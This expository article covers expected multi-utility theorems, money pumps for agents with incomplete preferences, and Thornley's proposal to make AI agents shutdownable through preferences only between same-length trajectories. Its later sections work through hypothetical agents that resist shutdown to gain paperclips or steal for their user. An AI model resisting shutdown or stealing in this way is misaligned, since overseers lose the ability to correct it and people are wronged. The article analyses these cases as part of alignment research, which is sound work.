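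Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, removed such ties for compact prize spaces. The construction takes an Aumann utility w, which exists by the 2004 theorem, and replaces each u in U with the functions u + w/n for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each new function ranks a strictly preferred lottery higher, because w does and u never ranks it lower. Together the new functions represent the same preference as U, because the terms w/n vanish in the limit. McCarthy and colleagues show that the same method works in general if an Aumann utility exists. In every uncountable dimension, however, they find a preference that has a multi-utility representation but no Aumann utility.

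The new set is not compact, since its functions approach u₁ without reaching it, and maximizing them can therefore miss undominated lotteries. Suppose the expected utilities (u₁, u₂) of the available lotteries fill a disc. The lottery with the highest u₁ is undominated, but any function that puts positive weight on both u₁ and u₂ has its maximum elsewhere on the edge of the disc, so this lottery maximizes no Aumann utility. Adding u₁ to the set would allow this lottery to be chosen, but would also bring back the dominated choice of A⁻ in the first menu.

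Evren shows that this difficulty is general. If a compact set of utilities represents a preference in the 2004 sense, and every one of them respects all strict preferences, then the preference is either complete or has no strict preferences at all. In the published version of that paper, which appeared in 2014, Evren therefore changes the representation. For a compact prize space, the theorem gives a compact set U of continuous Aumann utilities such that

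p ≻ q if and only if E(u, p) > E(u, q) for every u in U,

and p and q are indifferent if and only if their expectations are equal for every u in U.

The main continuity axiom, open-continuity, requires that for each lottery q, the lotteries strictly better than q form an open set, and so do those strictly worse. A strict preference therefore remains after any small enough change in either lottery. Under a second axiom, the agent is indifferent between p and q if p is both a limit of lotteries strictly better than q and a limit of lotteries strictly worse than q. With independence and at least one strict preference, these axioms are necessary and sufficient for the representation. A theorem of David Schmeidler implies that a preference with some strict rankings can satisfy both open-continuity and closedness only if it is complete, so Evren's theorem describes different preferences from the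 2004 theorem rather than refining it.

The new representation makes undominated options easy to find. If U is convex and the menu K is a convex set of lotteries, the undominated lotteries in K are exactly those that maximise the expectation of some u in U. Such maximisers are undominated because every u in U is an Aumann utility. Conversely, if q* is undominated, no lottery in K has a higher expected utility than q* for every u in U. A separating hyperplane then gives a weighted average of the utilities in U whose expectation q* maximises over K, and this average belongs to U because U is compact and convex.

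With weight α on u₁ and 1 − α on u₂, the three prizes compare as follows. A has value 1 + α, B has value 2 − 2α, and A⁻ is always worse than A. The maximum is A when α is above 1/3 and B when it is below. At exactly 1/3, every mixture of A and B is a maximum. The undominated lotteries are therefore the mixtures of A and B, and varying α is enough to find them all.

The drawback is that the agent may ignore an advantage that exists under only some of her utilities. With u₁ and u₂ in U, she no longer prefers an even chance of A or B to A⁻, although the even chance is better under u₂ and no worse under u₁. Evren accepts this in exchange for being able to maximise one utility at a time, and thinks it reasonable if the representation is treated as an analytical tool rather than a normative standard.

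The result also needs a convex menu. In Evren's example, an academic must book a restaurant for a guest who may prefer vegetarian food or meat. A vegetarian restaurant has value 1 under one utility and 0 under the other, a meat restaurant has the reverse, and a mixed restaurant that serves both less well has value 0.4 under each. None of the three dominates another. But every weighted average of the utilities gives one of the specialised restaurants at least 0.5, so no weighted average selects the mixed restaurant. Tossing a coin between the specialised restaurants is worth 0.5 under both utilities, which is strictly better than the mixed restaurant's 0.4. On a menu that is not convex, maximising the utilities in U one at a time finds only the options that remain undominated when the agent may also randomise.

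## What the theorem implies for coherence arguments and for agents with incomplete preferences

Coherence arguments hold that an agent must either maximise the expectation of one utility function or sometimes throw away something it wants. Writers on AI alignment use them to predict how capable AI systems will behave. On this view, a system that began with other preferences would notice the waste and change those preferences. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) cites versions of the argument by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and rejects it as applied to agents with incomplete preferences.

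A representation theorem alone cannot establish that an agent should have a single utility function. It describes the agents that satisfy certain axioms, but it doesn't show that an agent that violates one of them should change. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post, makes this objection to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorems of Dubra and colleagues and of Evren show that an agent can satisfy independence and closedness and still need a set of utilities to represent its preferences, so an argument for a single utility must justify completeness separately. The usual attempt uses money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own preferences.

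Evren's extension seems to have played little part in this debate. Thornley cites Aumann's 1962 paper on incomplete preferences. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) uses a representation theorem by the philosopher Richard Bradley. Online discussions cite the 2004 theorem when they describe an agent as a council of utility functions, each with a veto.

### The pump from A to A⁻

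The agent from the three-prize example prefers A to A⁻ but cannot compare either with B. If she holds A and a trader offers her B in exchange, she may accept, since she does not prefer A to B. If the trader then offers A⁻ for B, she may accept again. She would then have A⁻, although she could have kept A.

Her preferences don't force her to make these trades. Petersen therefore separates two properties. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences allow it to. The pump above threatens only the second property. Even an agent that never looks ahead is unexploitable under certainty, provided that no cycle of its preferences includes a strict preference.

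Petersen's remedy is a rule that takes earlier options into account, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that none of the others strictly beat earlier. An agent that has given up A for B therefore refuses A⁻. Petersen proves that the rule makes an agent opportunistic under certainty, and extends the result to uncertainty. If the agent simply follows its best current plan, the extension assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent would do afterwards. The assumption is not needed if the agent reasons backwards from its own future choices.

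The drawback is that her choice between A⁻ and B depends on her history. If she had started with B and never had access to A, she could have accepted A⁻. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson and others hold that a rational preference between two options cannot depend on the past in this way. Thornley answers that a designer of artificial agents only needs to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can. This is a good answer to the prediction that capable systems must end up with complete preferences, but it leaves open whether agents with incomplete preferences are fully rational.

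### When commitments amount to a weighted sum

There is also a pump in the other direction, in which the agent loses by refusing a trade. Suppose she holds A⁻ and can swap it for B, and then B for A. If she accepts only trades she strictly prefers, she refuses the first and never reaches A. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, base their case for completeness on this kind of loss.

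In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John therefore blocks the move from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks the move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can remain stuck with mushroom. They could instead sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with some probability. If the two probabilities are set so that anchovy comes up as often as before, the only net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas, which both men want. A single agent with incomplete preferences could bind itself in the same way.

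A simpler case puts numbers on the gain. An agent with utilities u₁ and u₂ will receive one of two equally likely offers. The first changes (u₁, u₂) by (+3, −1) and the second by (−1, +3). Each offer is incomparable with the status quo, so an agent that accepts only strict improvements refuses both. Before the offer arrives, its four policies have these expected results:

| Policy | Change in u₁ | Change in u₂ |
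|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept either offer | +1 | +1 |

Accepting either offer beats refusing both under each utility. The agent's preference over lotteries already includes this ranking, because a policy is a lottery over results. So the agent has a reason to commit in advance, without first deciding how much u₁ is worth in units of u₂.

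*A fungibility theorem* shows that the policy an agent commits to maximises some weighted sum of its values, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. The theorem assumes that the agent has finitely many values, that it can randomise between policies, and that no available policy does better than the chosen one on one value without doing worse on another. The proof uses a separating hyperplane, as does the proof of Evren's later result for compact sets of utilities.

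In the table, let u₁ have weight α and u₂ weight 1 − α. The first offer is worth 4α − 1 and the second 3 − 4α. Accepting either offer is optimal for every α from 1/4 to 3/4. Accepting only the first is optimal above that range, and accepting only the second is optimal below it. Three of the four policies therefore maximise a weighted sum, and the agent's preference doesn't determine which of them to choose. A commitment to accept either offer still leaves the preference incomplete. If an unexpected third offer of (+1, −1) arrives, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on u₁ both fit the commitment, but accepting is optimal only with the weight of 0.6.

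An agent's commitments determine more of its choices when it foresees more of the offers it will face. If it expects offers at every rate of exchange between u₁ and u₂ and knows their probabilities, an undominated policy must apply the same rate to all of them, which fixes α. Under these conditions, Wentworth and Lorell are right that a well-chosen policy looks like maximising a single utility function.

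Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* object that the weights may change with the menu. Consider an agent that always chooses the best option that gives u₁ and u₂ equal values. If the menu is (4, 0), (0, 2) and their mixtures, it picks the mixture worth (4/3, 4/3), which is optimal only if u₁ has weight 1/3. If the menu is (2, 0), (0, 4) and their mixtures, it again gets (4/3, 4/3), but u₁ must now have weight 2/3, so no single weighted sum reproduces both choices. The reply is that the agent should choose one policy for both menus. If the menus are equally likely, taking (4, 0) from the first and (0, 4) from the second yields (2, 2) on average, which is better under both utilities. This reply requires the agent to have probabilities for the menus it will face, and different probabilities can lead to different weights.

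Wentworth and Lorell note that their argument also assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, and that the agent is shortsighted while trading but farsighted when it signs the contract. They suggest that the second assumption could describe a system whose designer, or training process, looks further ahead than the system does. An agent that foresees the whole sequence of trades can go through B to reach A without a contract.

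Wentworth raised a different objection in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once an agent has chosen its plan, it acts as if its preferences were complete, and safety depends on its actual behaviour. Petersen replied that several plans were acceptable at the outset and that the agent might pick another if given the same choice again. He also proves a bound for agents that discover options they had not foreseen. Suppose the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. If preference and comparability are both transitive and there are no chance events, the number of options among which the agent's choice is arbitrary never falls below the number of classes. This rules out full completion, but it does not guarantee that the gaps a designer cares about will affect behaviour.

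Some philosophers may resist the first step, from (0, 0) to the policy worth (1, 1), because they doubt that an even chance of (+3, −1) and (−1, +3) can be better than the status quo when neither outcome is. This step is ruled out by Negative Dominance, the principle that one lottery is better than another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. An agent with an expected multi-utility representation violates the principle here. Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presents a puzzle about choice under uncertainty for agents who care about several dimensions of outcomes, and asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness. One could also keep preferences incomplete and give up independence, as Thornley's proposal for AI does.

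### Agents that do not mind when they are shut down

Thornley wants to give artificial agents incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition called POST. The agent then has no preference between two trajectories of different lengths, however good one of them is.

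If trajectories can have any finite length, the prize space is not compact. Evren's theorem still applies if the trajectories of each length form a compact set, as they do when only finitely many things can happen at each step. However, the theorem is about lotteries with compact support, which involve only finitely many lengths. A constant chance of shutdown at every step gives positive probability to infinitely many lengths, so that case requires bounded utilities or some other restriction.

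A set of utilities for POST is easy to write down. Let v(t) be a continuous function that gives the value of trajectory t, and let ℓ(t) be its length. Let U contain every function of the form

u(t) = v(t) + c(ℓ(t)),

where c assigns any real number to each length. If two lotteries give some length different probabilities, one choice of c favours the first lottery and another favours the second, so they are incomparable. If they give every length the same probability, c cancels out and the expectation of v decides. The agent therefore satisfies independence as well as POST. The numbers c(ℓ) must be unbounded. If none exceeded K in absolute value, an improvement in v of more than 2K would produce a preference between different lengths. When v is bounded, letting c range over all bounded functions gives the same preference over all lotteries, including those with infinitely many lengths.

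Unfortunately, this agent might still resist shutdown. Thornley gives the example of an agent that cares only about paperclips and has two options:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, since Resist yields 1.8 paperclips on average and Allow yields 1.2. For the agent with the set U, the two options are incomparable because the probabilities of the lengths differ between them, so it may choose either.

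Thornley therefore needs a stronger condition, Neutrality. Suppose that two lotteries give positive probability to the same lengths, and that the first is at least as good conditional on each length and better conditional on some length. A neutral agent then chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. Allow is better by one paperclip in both columns, so a neutral agent allows shutdown. In general, resisting shutdown uses resources, and a neutral agent never spends them to change when it is shut down.

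No expected multi-utility representation can combine Neutrality with POST. Take a short trajectory a and a better one a⁺ of the same length, and a longer trajectory b and a better one b⁺ of that length. For every ε between 0 and 1, a neutral agent prefers a⁺ with probability 1 − ε and b⁺ otherwise to b with probability 1 − ε and a otherwise. So every u in a representing set would have to satisfy

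(1 − ε)u(a⁺) + εu(b⁺) ≥ (1 − ε)u(b) + εu(a).

As ε tends to zero, this becomes u(a⁺) ≥ u(b). If this inequality holds for every u in the set, the agent considers a⁺ at least as good as b, which contradicts POST because they have different lengths. The argument applies to any set of utilities, including infinite sets and sets of discontinuous functions.

The current rule for lotteries, Neutrality+, shows where independence fails. For two lotteries with the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent computes the expected utility conditional on each length, adds up the results and chooses the lottery with the higher sum. The probabilities of the lengths do not enter. Suppose that the agent values money for its user equally at every length, and let

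- X be an even chance of a short trajectory that earns $2 or a long one that earns nothing;
- Y be an even chance of a short trajectory that earns nothing or a long one that earns $1;
- Z be a short trajectory that earns nothing, for certain.

X has the sum 2 + 0 = 2 and Y has 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent prefers X. This preference reverses when each is mixed equally with Z. In the mixture with X, the short trajectory has probability 3/4 and the agent earns $2 in a third of those cases, so the sum is 2/3. In the mixture with Y, the agent still earns $1 whenever the long trajectory occurs, so the sum is 1. The reversal violates independence, so no expected multi-utility representation exists, and neither the 2004 theorem nor Evren's applies.

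A variant of this example also shows that the rule is inconsistent with an assumption used to derive it. Thornley assumes a weak form of independence: if X and Y give the same probability to each length, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent after mixing both with any third lottery. If X earns $1 instead of $2, the agent is indifferent between X and Y, but the mixtures have the sums 1/3 and 1, so Neutrality+ makes it prefer the second. The proof uses the assumption only when the third lottery involves none of the lengths in X and Y, and restricting the assumption to those cases removes the conflict.

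The reversal also affects planning. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent Z on heads and a choice between X and Y on tails, with the original $2. Before the toss, the agent prefers to plan to choose Y, but after tails it prefers X. It might pay beforehand to have X removed. An agent that sticks to its plans avoids this cost, so the proposal relies on resolute choice here, as it does in the pump from A to A⁻.

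Thornley notes that Neutrality+ makes preferences complete among lotteries with the same possible lengths. He expects competent agents to face only such lotteries once deployed, because they should never give any length a probability of exactly zero. Preferential gaps would then appear only in training. In deployment, the agent would differ from an expected utility maximiser by violating independence, so defending the proposal takes more than showing that completeness is optional.

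Ignoring the probabilities of the lengths has practical drawbacks. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is not shut down early. The probability of early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. Stealing earns $1 more at each length, so the agent steals, although working has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3. Thornley replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that justifying this tax requires better evidence that shutdown would otherwise be hard.

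### Testing for gaps in AI systems

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function that discounts an agent's reward if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agents therefore learn to vary the length at random. Random choice shows that an agent lacks a preference, but the agent could be indifferent or have a preferential gap. To tell which, one has to improve one of the options slightly. An indifferent agent will then always choose the improved option, while an agent with a preferential gap may go on choosing at random.

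The same distinction matters when measuring language models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes. Larger models chose more decisively and consistently, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of increasingly complete preferences. But because the models had to pick one option, an even split of answers could reflect either indifference or a gap. Repeating such a comparison with one outcome slightly improved would help distinguish the two.
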